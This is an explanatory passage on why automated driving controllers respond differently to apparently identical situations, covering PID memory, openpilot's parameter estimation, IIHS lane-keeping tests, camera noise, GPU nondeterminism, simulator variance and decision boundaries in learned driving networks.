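The accumulated total is internal state, so to reproduce the difference, an engineer would need the camera images and either that total or enough data from the preceding road to calculate it.

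How far back this memory goes depends on how the programmer stores the errors. Scenic, a tool for writing driving simulations, includes a PID speed controller that keeps only the last ten errors, at intervals of 0.1 seconds. If the steering controller did the same, errors older than one second would have no effect on the integral term. But it would then hardly correct for the crossfall, because removing a persistent offset requires a longer record of errors. A steady error would add only a tenth to the proportional steering, so the shift at 15 m/s would fall only from 24 to 22 cm.

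### Tyre slip and gains that vary with speed

In a real turn, tyres point slightly away from the direction they travel. This difference, called slip, creates the sideways force. In most passenger cars the front tyres slip more than the rear, so the car turns less than the kinematic model predicts. A common correction replaces the wheelbase L in the formula with L + K × v², where K measures how strongly the car resists turning.

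With a plausible K of 0.002 radians per m/s², the lateral acceleration at 30 m/s is 2.8 times that at 15 m/s instead of four times. If nothing else changed, this weaker response would raise the phase margin at 40 m/s from −19.5° to about 22°. But tyres also take time to build up force, which adds lag that this correction leaves out. The example shows why speed matters, but its limit of 35 m/s does not apply to any particular car.

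A tyre's cornering stiffness, the force it produces for a given amount of slip, varies with temperature, wear and the road surface, according to *Real-Time Cornering Stiffness Estimation and Road Friction State Classification* (2024). The same steering angle can therefore turn the same car by different amounts on a dry and a wet day. openpilot allows for slip at practically all speeds, using the kinematic model only below 0.1 m/s, where slip has no meaning (*Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model*).

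Engineers usually compensate for the effect of speed by making the gains depend on it. Corno, Panzani and colleagues note that researchers agree on including vehicle speed in steering controller design, whatever method they use. In the example, dividing both gains by four at 30 m/s restores the phase margin to 29°. It also brings back the 24 cm shift on the sloping road, because the car now reacts to an error as weakly as it did at 15 m/s. The integral term can remove that shift, but only by making the steering depend more on the car's recent history.

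Some systems switch between sets of gains instead of varying them smoothly. Apollo's *How to Tune Control Parameters*, a guide to an open-source driving platform, describes different PID gains for high and low speeds. Those gains control the car's speed, but a steering controller can switch gains in the same way. A car travelling near the changeover speed could then respond to the same error with either set of gains.

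Varying the gains does not remove the mechanical limits. Corno and colleagues point out that friction and backlash (small free play in the steering mechanism) limit how accurately a car can follow its path. With free play, a tiny steering command may do nothing, depending on which way the wheels last turned.

### Parameters estimated while driving

Fixed gains work best when the car matches the model. Cars leave the factory with small differences, tyres wear, and a workshop can fit a steering sensor at a slight angle. Some controllers therefore measure the car's characteristics as it drives.

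openpilot, from the company comma, is useful here because anyone can read its code. According to *openpilot Documentation*, it provides adaptive cruise control and lane centring on more than 250 car models through a device that owners install. A neural network plans the path, and conventional control code turns the plan into steering commands. An outside review from March 2026, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), lists three steering controllers, based on torque, PID and steering angle, in a control loop that runs 100 times a second.

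The program in *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* estimates the steering parameters with a Kalman filter, a method for combining a prediction with imperfect measurements. The filter uses the car's speed, its steering angle and the current parameters to predict how fast the car should be turning. It compares this prediction with the measured turning rate and adjusts the parameters to account for part of the difference. It makes smaller adjustments when the measurement is less certain.

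The filter estimates the steering ratio, the tyre stiffness, the sideways slope of the road and the steering offset, which is the angle the sensor shows when the car drives straight. It learns from steering only when the car is above a minimum speed and the steering wheel is within 45 degrees of straight ahead. The program marks the results as invalid if the estimated steering ratio is less than half or more than twice the standard value for that car model.

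Without an integral term, a steering offset shifts the car in the example by the same distance at every speed, whereas the shift caused by crossfall shrinks as the car goes faster. With a steering ratio of 16, a sensor error of one degree at the steering wheel is 0.0011 radians at the front wheels and shifts the car 11 cm. Once the filter has estimated the offset, the controller can subtract it. If a workshop then straightens the steering, the stored value is wrong until the filter corrects it, and the car may briefly drive worse than before the repair. Autoware also estimates steering offset with a Kalman filter, based on the kinematic model.

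About once a minute, openpilot saves the steering ratio, the average offset and the tyre stiffness. On the next drive it restores the first two but resets the stiffness to its standard value. According to a comment in the code, this is because the estimated stiffness can fall on a wet road and would then be too low for the next drive. The reset also makes the car start every wet drive with a stiffness value for dry roads.

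The software also needs a separate estimate of how the car responds to steering torque. In its 2022 release notes, *openpilot 0.9.0*, comma explains that a car's lateral acceleration rises almost in proportion to steering torque, after correcting for the slope of the road. The exact relation depends on tyre wear, tyre pressure, road quality and the steering column. The average values comma had been using for each model did not suit every car. Since that release, a program called torqued has learned the relation and the steering friction for each car, and saved both at the end of a drive for use on the next.

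In 2025 comma added an estimate of the delay to openpilot. The release notes *openpilot 0.9.9* define this delay as the time the car takes to reach the lateral acceleration that openpilot commands, and say that it varies even between cars of the same model. At first the program only recorded its estimates. Two months later, after checking the data, comma began using them for steering in *openpilot 0.10*. It said it expected more accurate steering on some cars, but published no before-and-after measurements. A small error in the estimate could matter, since the worked example could tolerate only 0.08 seconds of extra delay at 30 m/s.

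Like camera calibration, these values can make two cars with identical network weights steer differently. openpilot carries over only a few physical quantities from the last drive, such as how much torque the steering needs, so it does not learn from having handled a roundabout badly.

For replaying recorded drives, openpilot's code has a separate mode that keeps the saved tyre stiffness instead of resetting it.

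### Lane-keeping tests on real roads

As with ACC, road tests are the main outside evidence of how much production lane keeping varies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2018), a research group funded by US car insurers, tested five cars on open roads with no other vehicles nearby. Engineers drove each car six times through each of three curves, with radii from 1,300 to 2,000 feet, and six times over each of three hills. Some runs were invalid, so the totals differ.

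| Car | Road | Stayed in lane | Touched line | Crossed line | System switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 BMW 5-series | Curves | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| | Hills | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class | Curves | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| | Hills | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 Tesla Model 3 | Curves | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Hills | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 Tesla Model S | Curves | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Hills | 5 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
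| 2018 Volvo S90 | Curves | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| | Hills | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Most of these cars must have stayed in their lane on some runs of a particular curve or hill and not on other runs of the same one. IIHS published only totals for the three curves and the three hills, but the totals are enough to show this. The Mercedes, for example, completed 17 valid runs on curves, which must have been six on two curves and five on the third. It stayed in its lane on nine of them. If it had always succeeded or always failed on each curve, the total would have been 0, 5, 6, 11, 12 or 17.

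The same reasoning applies to the Volvo on curves and the Model S on hills. IIHS does not report the exact speed or lighting for each run, so readers cannot tell from the totals what differed between runs.

Hills are difficult because the crest hides the lane markings beyond it, so for a moment the controller has no direct measurement of the error. IIHS reported that the Model S swerved left and right at crests until it regained its position in the lane, and often entered the next lane or the shoulder.

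A PID controller could behave similarly. If the measured position jumped by 20 cm within a tenth of a second when the markings reappeared, the example's derivative term alone would turn the wheels by 0.02 radians. At 25 m/s, this would accelerate the car sideways at about 4.5 m/s², which is why practical controllers smooth or limit this term. Tesla has not published that car's control law, so the cause of its swerving remains unknown.

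The Model 3, running software version 8.1, stayed in its lane on 17 of 18 hill runs, and the Model S, running version 7.1, on 5 of 18. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the newer software, because the cars also differed in size, steering and tyres, and probably in hardware. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018), the full issue in which the tests appeared, does not specify the hardware in either test car, though it describes a group of 2014–16 Model S cars with "version 1" of Tesla's sensors in a separate insurance study. In the forum thread *IIHS compares driver assistance Tesla, MB, BMW Volvo*, a member assumed that the Model 3 had second-generation hardware and that the Model S probably had first-generation hardware.

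Later tests measured different things. Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018), from the European car-safety programme, found that Autopilot on the Model S gave the driver a high level of support in steering and braking. It warned that drivers could rely on the system too much, because in some situations they still had to correct the car instantly. AAA's 2025 tests in traffic jams counted problems per mile, so they do not show how often a car handles the same bend in the same way.

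Aftermarket Matters' *Curves pose bump in the road for driving automation* reports on a later IIHS study of ordinary driving. Wen Hu and her colleagues analysed four weeks of data from 39 drivers in two Range Rover Evoques and two Volvo S90s. Volvo drivers were 75 percent less likely to be using Pilot Assist, which combines cruise control with lane centring, on the sharpest curves than on straight roads. The sharpest curves were those with radii below 2,292 feet, which would have included all three curves from 2018, where the S90 crossed the line in 8 of 17 runs. The researchers did not determine whether the drivers had switched Pilot Assist off or it had deactivated itself.

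## Why the same input almost never occurs twice

The road was the same on every run of the IIHS tests, but the controller may not have received the same input. "The same input" can mean the same camera frame, the same sequence of frames, or the same input together with the same internal state. Only the last guarantees the same command, and only if the controller is deterministic.

### One view at two speeds

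Suppose a car passes a lamp post at 10 m/s on one trip and at 20 m/s on the next, and the front camera records exactly the same frame both times. A controller that used only this frame would have to issue the same command at both speeds.

Driving networks normally use more than one frame. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, openpilot's driving model runs 20 times a second. The outside review *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* reports that its planning network uses ten frames, taken at five a second over the last two seconds. If a car approaches a lamp post at 10 m/s, the previous frame in this set shows the post 2 metres further away, and the oldest was taken 18 metres back. At 20 m/s, these distances are 4 and 36 metres. Two trips at these speeds can therefore share a frame but not a sequence, so the network can respond differently even without a speed reading.

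Two cars can also receive the same sequence but differ in internal state. One may have stored the speed limit from a sign it passed a minute ago, even though the sign does not appear in the last two seconds of video. Similarly, the integral term of the lane-keeping car that came off a sloping road still held the correction for the slope.

Different histories can also lead to the same state. The miniature controller from the shadow example stores 0.8 times its old average plus 0.2 times the new score. If it starts at 0.4, scores of 0.6 and then 0.4 bring it to 0.432, and so do scores of 0.35 and then 0.6. From then on, a deterministic controller will treat the two cars the same way as long as their inputs match.

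A simple controller often receives exactly the same input more than once. Suppose an adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead in steps of 10 cm up to 100 metres, and the speeds of both cars in steps of 0.1 m/s up to 40 m/s. It has 160 million possible inputs at a given setting, but in steady traffic it receives only a few hundred of them, and the same one recurs within minutes. A camera frame has so many more possible values that the same frame practically never occurs twice.

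### Camera noise in a still scene

Even a parked car facing a wall would not record the same frame twice, because the photons that make up light reach each pixel at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons per exposure on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. A pixel that averages 2,500 photons typically varies by about 50, or 2 percent. In dim light, with an average of 100 photons, the variation is 10 percent.

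Images commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. If 10,000 photons correspond to 255, the pixel with 2,500 photons has a value of about 64, and the noise typically moves it by 1.3 steps. Two successive frames would show the same value at this pixel only about one time in five. The camera's electronics add more noise.

Now take a colour image 800 pixels wide and 264 pixels high. With three colour values per pixel, it contains 633,600 values. Assume that each value independently has an even chance of repeating, which is generous for the pixel above. The probability that the whole frame repeats is

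(1/2)^633,600 ≈ 10^−190,733

The assumptions are rough. Values in a real image are not independent, because each pixel usually measures one colour and the camera's software fills in the other two from the pixels around it. Completely black or overexposed pixels also repeat almost every time. But far weaker assumptions lead to the same conclusion. If 999 out of every 1,000 values were certain to repeat, the probability would still be about 10^−191. Even a fleet of six million cars recording 20 frames a second for a century would produce fewer than 10^35 pairs of frames to compare.

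Noise of this kind can change a network's output. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a Samsung phone that photographed a water bottle twice within a couple of seconds, without anyone touching or moving it in between. The photos looked identical to the naked eye, but a network that labels objects made different predictions for them. Because this is a single pair of photos and the network was not driving a car, the example does not show how often this would happen on the road.

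### Differences between two drives

Changes on the road alter the input more than the noise does. The sun moves about 2.5 degrees across the sky in ten minutes. When it is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 17-metre shadow, whose tip moves roughly a metre in those ten minutes. Rain fills the rough surface of the asphalt with water, so the road reflects headlights and sky like a mirror, and lane markings can disappear in the glare. Other vehicles hide different parts of the road each time the car comes past.

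The camera's position and angle also vary. If the 800-pixel-wide image covers a horizontal angle of 60 degrees and the car drives 10 cm further to the left, a mark 10 metres ahead shifts by about 7 pixels. If luggage makes the rear of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase sink 2 cm more than the front, the camera tips up by 0.4 degrees and the horizon drops by 5 pixels in the image. A controller that calculated distances from the stored camera pitch would then estimate that a mark 50 metres ahead was only 40 metres away.

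Photon noise differs in every frame, so it largely cancels out when a network combines many pixels and several frames. A low sun or a heavily loaded boot affects every frame of the drive in the same way, so averaging does not remove its effect. Dirt on the lens also covers the same pixels from frame to frame while the scene moves. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) notes that driver-assistance networks can be highly sensitive to variations in lighting, road shape and noise.

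### Which differences matter to a controller

Exact repetition may matter little, because a good controller should brake for a pedestrian whatever the last digit of each pixel is, and real controllers largely do. If photon noise regularly changed the steering command by a noticeable amount, the wheel of a parked car would twitch many times a second. A network's early layers combine many pixels in a way similar to averaging, and the average of 100 pixels with independent noise varies only a tenth as much as a single pixel.

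The objection is right that most noise does not change the controller's command. But predicting what a controller will do requires knowing which differences it ignores, and the number of changed pixels does not show that. Two frames can differ in every pixel and lead to the same command, while a difference limited to a small patch can matter if the patch covers a child's legs between parked cars.

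What matters is relevant similarity. Two situations are relevantly similar for a controller if its commands in both are close enough for the purpose at hand:

|F(x, s; w) − F(x′, s′; w)| ≤ ε

Here x and s are the input and internal state in one situation, x′ and s′ are those in the other, and ε is the largest difference in the command that the engineer will accept. An ε of half a degree at the steering wheel might be small enough for lane keeping on a straight road but too large for parking.

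The designer of a hand-written law chooses which differences in the input affect the output, and by how much. The cruise control formula has no term for the colour of the car ahead, so the colour cannot affect the result directly. With a k1 of 0.2, an extra metre of gap changes the commanded acceleration by 0.2 m/s², at any speed and in any weather. However, if a camera network measures the gap, the colour of the car can still affect the measurement that goes into the formula.

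Training an end-to-end network determines which differences between inputs affect its command. Those differences are encoded in the weights, but people cannot read them there as they can read k1. The network may respond in the same way to a van and a lorry, which look different to a person, and differently to two shadows that look alike. Engineers therefore have to measure which differences matter by changing one feature of the scene, keeping the context the same, and recording the command.

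Small differences add up, so the first and last situations in a chain can differ greatly even if each is similar to the next. Suppose an engineer counts two situations as similar when their steering angles differ by no more than 0.5 degrees, and each slight darkening of a shadow turns the wheel 0.4 degrees further. Each situation is then similar to the next, but after five steps the wheel has turned 2 degrees, so the first and last are not similar.

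### Replaying a drive bit for bit

If an engineer replayed a log that was exact to the last bit, on the same computer and from the same starting state, any difference in the commands between replays would have to come from the computation.

One possible cause is the order in which the computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 1000 first, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, and the second 0.4 disappears the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A controller that swerved at any total above 1000 would drive straight in the first case and swerve in the second. Real computers often keep about seven digits or more, so the differences are usually much smaller, but a network adds millions of products.

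Rounding alone does not make a result random. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that the same additions in the same order give the same slightly wrong result every time. But graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips can combine the parts in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on training a language model in a way that others can check, therefore distinguishes repeatability on one machine from agreement between machines, because a program that repeats perfectly on one machine can still give a slightly different result on another.

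In the best recent test of repeatability, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran several language models repeatedly on NVIDIA GPUs. The outputs were identical to the last bit as long as the GPU type, software, number format and batch size (how many requests the GPU handles together) stayed the same, even on different cards of the same type.

Cankaya found only one source of true randomness: atomic additions, in which parallel threads add their parts to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In these tests, the randomness occurred only in certain routines for models with compressed weights. A car's network normally processes its own frames in a fixed format, so changes in batch size should rarely affect it. However, *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that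 deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to the order of additions, so a manufacturer would have to test its own software.

Differences between machines are more likely. GPU software offers several routines, called kernels, for the same operation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that two types of GPU need not use the same one. Even two chips of the same type can run the same weights with different kernels. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes a tool that selects the fastest available kernel for each layer of a trained network and stores the result in a file called an engine.

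In *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, daniel.widmann was told that one engine should give the same result for the same input. Rebuilding the engine could produce a different one, because TensorRT chooses kernels by how fast they run during the build. In another thread, *Deterministic TensorRT optimization*, domagoj.krivosic reported preparing the same model twice in a row on NVIDIA's driving computer, using an old version of TensorRT, and getting two files of different sizes. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by building the engine once for each type of computer and sending that file to every car.

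Differences this small usually leave the decision unchanged. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on one processor with two sets of kernels. The outputs differed in at least one bit for all 1,000 test images, but the predicted label never changed. On average, the outputs agreed in the first 15 of 23 bits, or to about one part in 30,000. The differences began in the network's first layer and partly faded in later ones.

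An 8-bit version of the same network, which represents its values as whole numbers between layers, gave identical outputs with both sets of kernels. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition does not affect the result as long as no total exceeds the available range.

These results support the objection that tiny differences are irrelevant, but there are exceptions close to a decision boundary. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra cite earlier experiments in which researchers constructed images so close to a boundary that the label depended on the processor. An ordinary drive would rarely produce such an image.

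Timing can make a larger difference than rounding. A driving computer runs many programs at once, and its operating system decides which goes first. If the network finishes late, the controller may have to skip a frame or use an older one. At 20 frames a second, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 1.5 metres during the 50 milliseconds of one missed frame. An exact replay therefore requires a log of which frame the network used at each step and when the result arrived, as well as the images themselves.

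*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) reports tests of a small wheeled robot steered by a neural network in a simulator. It lists image capture, the network's varying run time and message delays among the reasons the same test can end differently. Programming errors can have the same effect. One cause suggested in the forum thread *TensorRT Custom Plugin Produces Non-Deterministic Results with Identical Inputs Across 20 Iterations* is a routine that leaves part of its output memory unwritten, so values from an earlier calculation remain there.

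Finally, a planner may use random numbers on purpose. A diffusion planner usually starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a path. If a parked van can be passed early or late, the random numbers may determine which path the planner produces. The other system in the study by Valle and colleagues, a lift controller, has this kind of randomness without the timing problems. It assigns lifts to passengers with a search method that involves chance, so it can send different lifts in two runs of the same test even though the simulated building is deterministic.

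Engineers can make such a planner repeatable by logging the random draw or the seed used to generate it. The draw then becomes part of the input. Without it, even a perfect camera recording would not determine the path.

### Repeated runs in a simulator

Engineers use a simulator to repeat a whole drive in closed loop, but simulator runs can vary too. Valle and colleagues cite a study by Amini and colleagues that repeated automatically generated driving tests. Depending on the set-up, 4 to 68 percent of the tests had "soft" flakiness, meaning measurements varied between runs. "Hard" flakiness, in which the same test sometimes passes and sometimes fails, reached 74 percent in some set-ups.

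CARLA, a free driving simulator that many researchers use, runs on a game engine. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA can behave differently when started twice with the same configuration. CARLA also does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place, so two runs with the same settings may have unrecorded differences in traffic.

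Changing the simulator also makes a difference, and this difference is not due to chance. Sorokin and colleagues ran one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Each simulator draws the road and models the car's motion differently, so the same road design gave the network three different inputs.

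In 2021, Chance and colleagues made the classic measurements of CARLA's own variation by running six tests at a T-junction 1,000 times each. The cars followed fixed points using PID controllers, with no driving network, so any variation had to come from the simulation itself. At each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of every car's and pedestrian's position across the repeats. The table shows the largest values.

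| Test | Collision | Largest deviation in all data | Largest deviation before any collision, with computer load up to 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | No | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars | Yes | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | No | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | Yes | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians | No | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians | Yes | Practically zero | Practically zero |

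Most of the variation came from collisions involving a car and from heavy load on the computer running the simulator. When a car hit the pedestrian, the car's path after the impact differed from run to run. About five seconds later, the other car's path also began to vary, although that car had not touched anything. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation under high load but did not remove it, which suggests the order in which the computer ran its tasks was part of the cause.

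Rare deviations are easy to miss. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. An engineer who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a 74 percent chance of seeing none of them. Chance and colleagues recommend treating any driving controller added to the simulation as a separate source of variation.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) found the same weakness at collisions in tests with complete driving systems. The study ran one CARLA test five times with the same traffic seed, twice from exactly the same command. Each run ended with a driving score of either 53.7 or 32.2. This score is the share of the route that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other violations.

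The runs matched exactly until a collision, where the simulator's physics calculations diverged. Slightly different commands from the driving system would normally have separated the cars' paths earlier, so both the simulator and the driving system were repeatable in this test up to the impact. The 21.5-point difference therefore does not show that the driving system made a different choice on the approach. Bulat and colleagues treat each CARLA run as a single sample and combine several in the rest of their study, which measures where driving systems switch from going to stopping.

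They also tested a warehouse robot in another simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. An audit found that their set-up, which used one simulator version and one type of GPU, was repeatable to the last bit, so any difference between repeats had to come from the robot's navigation policy, the network that chooses its movements. They sampled the policy five times for each gap.

In one set of tests, the robot had to pass between carts and pallets. It could have fit through eight of the gaps, and each was tested five times. The robot attempted the gap in 39 of those 40 runs, so at one gap it must have gone four times and held back once. Here the policy made different choices in the same simulated aisle.

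## How changes in the scene alter a neural network's driving decisions

The warehouse robot that went for the same gap four times and held back once was probably near a point at which its choice changes. Engineers look for such points by measuring sensitivity, the change in a controller's output divided by the change in its input:

sensitivity = |F(x′, s; w) − F(x, s; w)| / |x′ − x|

Usually x′ differs from x in only one feature, such as the width of a gap. In the cruise control law with k1 = 0.2, the sensitivity to following distance is 0.2 m/s² per metre, whether the leader is 20 or 80 metres away. A neural network's sensitivity to a feature can be close to zero in one scene and very high in another.

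### Smooth responses and switches

Some responses to a change in the scene are gradual. If a cyclist rides slightly further from the kerb, the car steers slightly further out. Other responses switch between two choices, such as going and stopping. The miniature controller from the shadow example works this way. If its running average is 0.45 on arrival, it drives straight on at any score up to 0.70 and swerves at any higher score. A rise in the score from 0.60 to 0.69 therefore changes nothing, but a rise from 0.69 to 0.71 makes the car swerve.

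In that context, the decision boundary is a score of 0.70. It drops to 0.42 when the running average is 0.52, and when the average is 0.2, no score can make the car swerve.

Better engineering can move the point at which a network switches from one decision to another, but cannot remove it. A controller that drives through an open gap and stops at a closed one has to change its decision at some width in between. Blending two decisions is often worse than choosing either one, since a car that steers halfway between passing a bollard on the left and passing it on the right will hit the bollard.

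Small differences in the scene matter most near the point where the decision changes. Suppose a controller enters a gap whenever it measures the width as more than 2.80 metres, and its measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. It stops about 3 times in 100,000 when the true width is 3 metres, 16 percent of the time at 2.85 metres, and half the time at 2.80 metres. If a neighbour parks 5 cm further out, the chance of stopping rises from 16 to 50 percent at the 2.85-metre gap but barely changes at the 3-metre gap.

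A controller must also be highly sensitive to some small differences. In the 800-by-264-pixel image from the earlier example, a traffic-light lens 30 cm across covers about 14 pixels at a distance of 50 metres. When the light turns from green to red, the car has to stop in response to a change in fewer than 30 of the image's 211,200 pixels.

### A gap that narrows step by step

Bulat and colleagues located such boundaries for seven controllers in the CARLA simulator. Six are learned. The seventh, which they call the expert, follows written rules and gets exact data from the simulator. One of the learned controllers, PlanT 2.0, gets a list of objects instead of camera images.

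The experiment used seven families of scenes, each varying one measured factor. Two families narrow a corridor, one between parked cars and the other between street barriers and a vending machine. In two more, a vending machine sticks out into the lane by varying amounts, alone in one family and with two waste bins in the other. A fifth swaps one roadside object for another. The last two involve a left turn across oncoming cars, and one varies the cars' speed while the other varies their spacing. Each family has 10 to 14 variants. Each controller drove every variant with three traffic seeds, the numbers from which CARLA generates its traffic, except that the expert did not run the barrier family and PlanT 2.0 did not run the object family.

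For each controller, Bulat and colleagues estimated two curves. Commitment is the probability that the car attempts the passage, and competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. To find the boundary on a curve, they usually fitted

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

where x is the factor they varied, such as the width, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. At the boundary x*, the probability is one half. Where commitment is higher than competence, the car sometimes attempts a passage that it cannot complete cleanly.

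In the set of scenes with two parked cars, the corridor narrows in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, but any corridor narrower than 2.30 metres counts as blocked, to allow for mirrors and some clearance. The table shows the results for the expert and five of the learned controllers.

| Controller | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Stops in 12 runs at blocked widths | Mean driving score at blocked widths |
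|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | None, always goes | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | None, always goes | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

TFv6, which uses a camera, radar and LiDAR (a laser distance sensor), has the best-matched pair of boundaries among the learned controllers. It stopped in every run where the gap was too narrow to pass, but also in 8 of the 24 runs where the gap was passable. The 95 percent interval for its commitment boundary runs from 2.59 to 3.06 metres. The test therefore supports a forecast for a 3.5-metre gap, but gives little basis for predicting what TFv6 will do on a particular pass at 2.8 metres.

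BridgeDrive and SimLingo drove on even when the two parked cars completely blocked the lane, and BridgeDrive pushed one of the cars up to 55 metres. The width of the gap between the cars had no measurable effect on whether they drove on. CARLA's driving score obscures this because it rewards progress along the route, and SimLingo scored higher for pushing through than the other controllers did for stopping. One trained version of PlanT 2.0 stopped in 3 of 12 blocked runs, while two other versions stopped in none.

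With only three runs per variant, a controller that stopped in 30 percent of passes at some width would still get through all three 34 percent of the time. Bulat and colleagues pool the three runs at each width and report an interval with each boundary to allow for run-to-run variance. More runs would narrow the intervals, but one round with all seven controllers already takes about 220 hours on a single graphics processor.

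### The same obstacle in different surroundings

The boundary of 2.82 metres applies only between those parked cars. Between the barriers and the vending machine, TFv6 attempted every gap down to 2.32 metres, and below about 2.69 metres it scraped the barriers instead of stopping. SimLingo needed the widest gap between parked cars but passed the narrowest one between barriers, at 2.44 metres. Neither result could have been predicted from the width of the gap alone.

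TFv6 also stopped when it had plenty of room to pass. In the family with a vending machine and two bins, it did so in 20 of 36 runs, although every variant was passable and the road was otherwise open. It stopped even when nothing stuck out into the lane. It passed cleanly in all three runs only at the deepest intrusion, where a controller judging free space should have been most cautious. Bulat and colleagues suggest that TFv6 reacted to the clutter itself. TF++, SimLingo and the expert passed cleanly every time.

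The object family tests this more directly by placing fourteen objects, from a traffic cone to a trampoline, at the roadside one at a time. Each stuck out half a metre into the lane and left about 8 metres free. TFv6 drove past twelve of them cleanly with every seed, but did not drive past the vending machine or the plastic chair with two seeds out of three.

TFv6 refused to pass in only 4 of 42 runs, but all four refusals involved the same two objects. That would happen about 1 percent of the time if refusals occurred at random across the runs, so the object probably mattered. Because the objects also differ in size and shape, the test does not show which property TFv6 responded to. With the third seed, TFv6 passed both the vending machine and the chair, so a change in traffic was enough to alter its response to the same object in the same position. Four of the other controllers passed all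 fourteen objects in every run, and BridgeDrive merely hesitated at the vending machine.

At the left turn, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo had no clear competence boundary, because they collided at long gaps in the oncoming traffic as well as at short ones. The estimated boundary for TFv6 is 2.87 seconds in the family that varies the speed of the oncoming cars, but the interval around that estimate runs from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds. Across both left-turn families, each controller met 29 gaps that were too short to use. The expert waited at 13 of them, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other learned controllers at none.

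All of these tests ran in a simulator, so nobody knows whether real cars with these controllers would have the same boundaries.

### Cues that accompany the right action

A controller can choose correctly for months by relying on a cue that has no direct bearing on safety, and the mistake shows only when the cue and the hazard stop occurring together. To separate the two, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes for *Fail2Drive*. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but the second changed one aspect of the scene. For example, an animal crossed the road instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales blocked both lanes.

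The researchers tested seven learned controllers with three seeds each. When the routes were altered, the share that a controller completed successfully fell by an average of 22.8 percent of its original value. SimLingo's share fell from 79.3 to 55.0 percent. The share for a rule-based controller that the researchers had extended to handle the new scenes fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 percent, so the altered routes were drivable.

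The clearest example is a construction site in the car's own lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score and the success rate into one score out of 100. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at the normal site but 0 when they removed the cones and left the large warning sign, even though the simulator gave it the sign's exact position. TF++ dropped from 33 to 0 when the warning sign was missing. PlanT 2.0 also made a wide evasive manoeuvre around a single mailbox on the centre line, apparently because cones at CARLA's construction sites stand in a similar place.

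In normal training scenes, cones and a blocked lane occur together, so a network that changes lane for cones performs as well as one that changes lane for the obstruction. On a real road, wind could blow some cones away while the lane stays blocked, and a network that relies on cones might then fail to change lane. A driver who passed the same roadworks the day before might not notice that some cones had gone.

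Many other changes had little effect. When an unfamiliar object called for braking rather than steering, the combined score of the four strongest controllers fell by only 7.2 percent on average. Snow or stickers on a stop sign did not affect three of the four, and the fourth, SimLingo, still stopped, but further from the line. But the combined score fell by an average of 53.6 percent when the scene required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or following pedestrians at walking pace.

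A network that learns by imitation is trained on what the human did but not on why, so it can base its decisions on something that merely accompanied the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) calls this causal misidentification.

Suppose a person brakes 30 times during a ten-minute drive while a camera records 20 frames a second. The driver starts or stops braking in only 60 of the 12,000 frames, so a controller that always repeats the previous command would agree with the driver in 99.5 percent of them. On the road, it would never brake, because it would keep repeating its own initial command not to brake. A test on recorded data can therefore miss the problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, point out that confused controllers typically do well in open loop, where their commands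 don't affect what happens next, and badly in closed loop, where they do.

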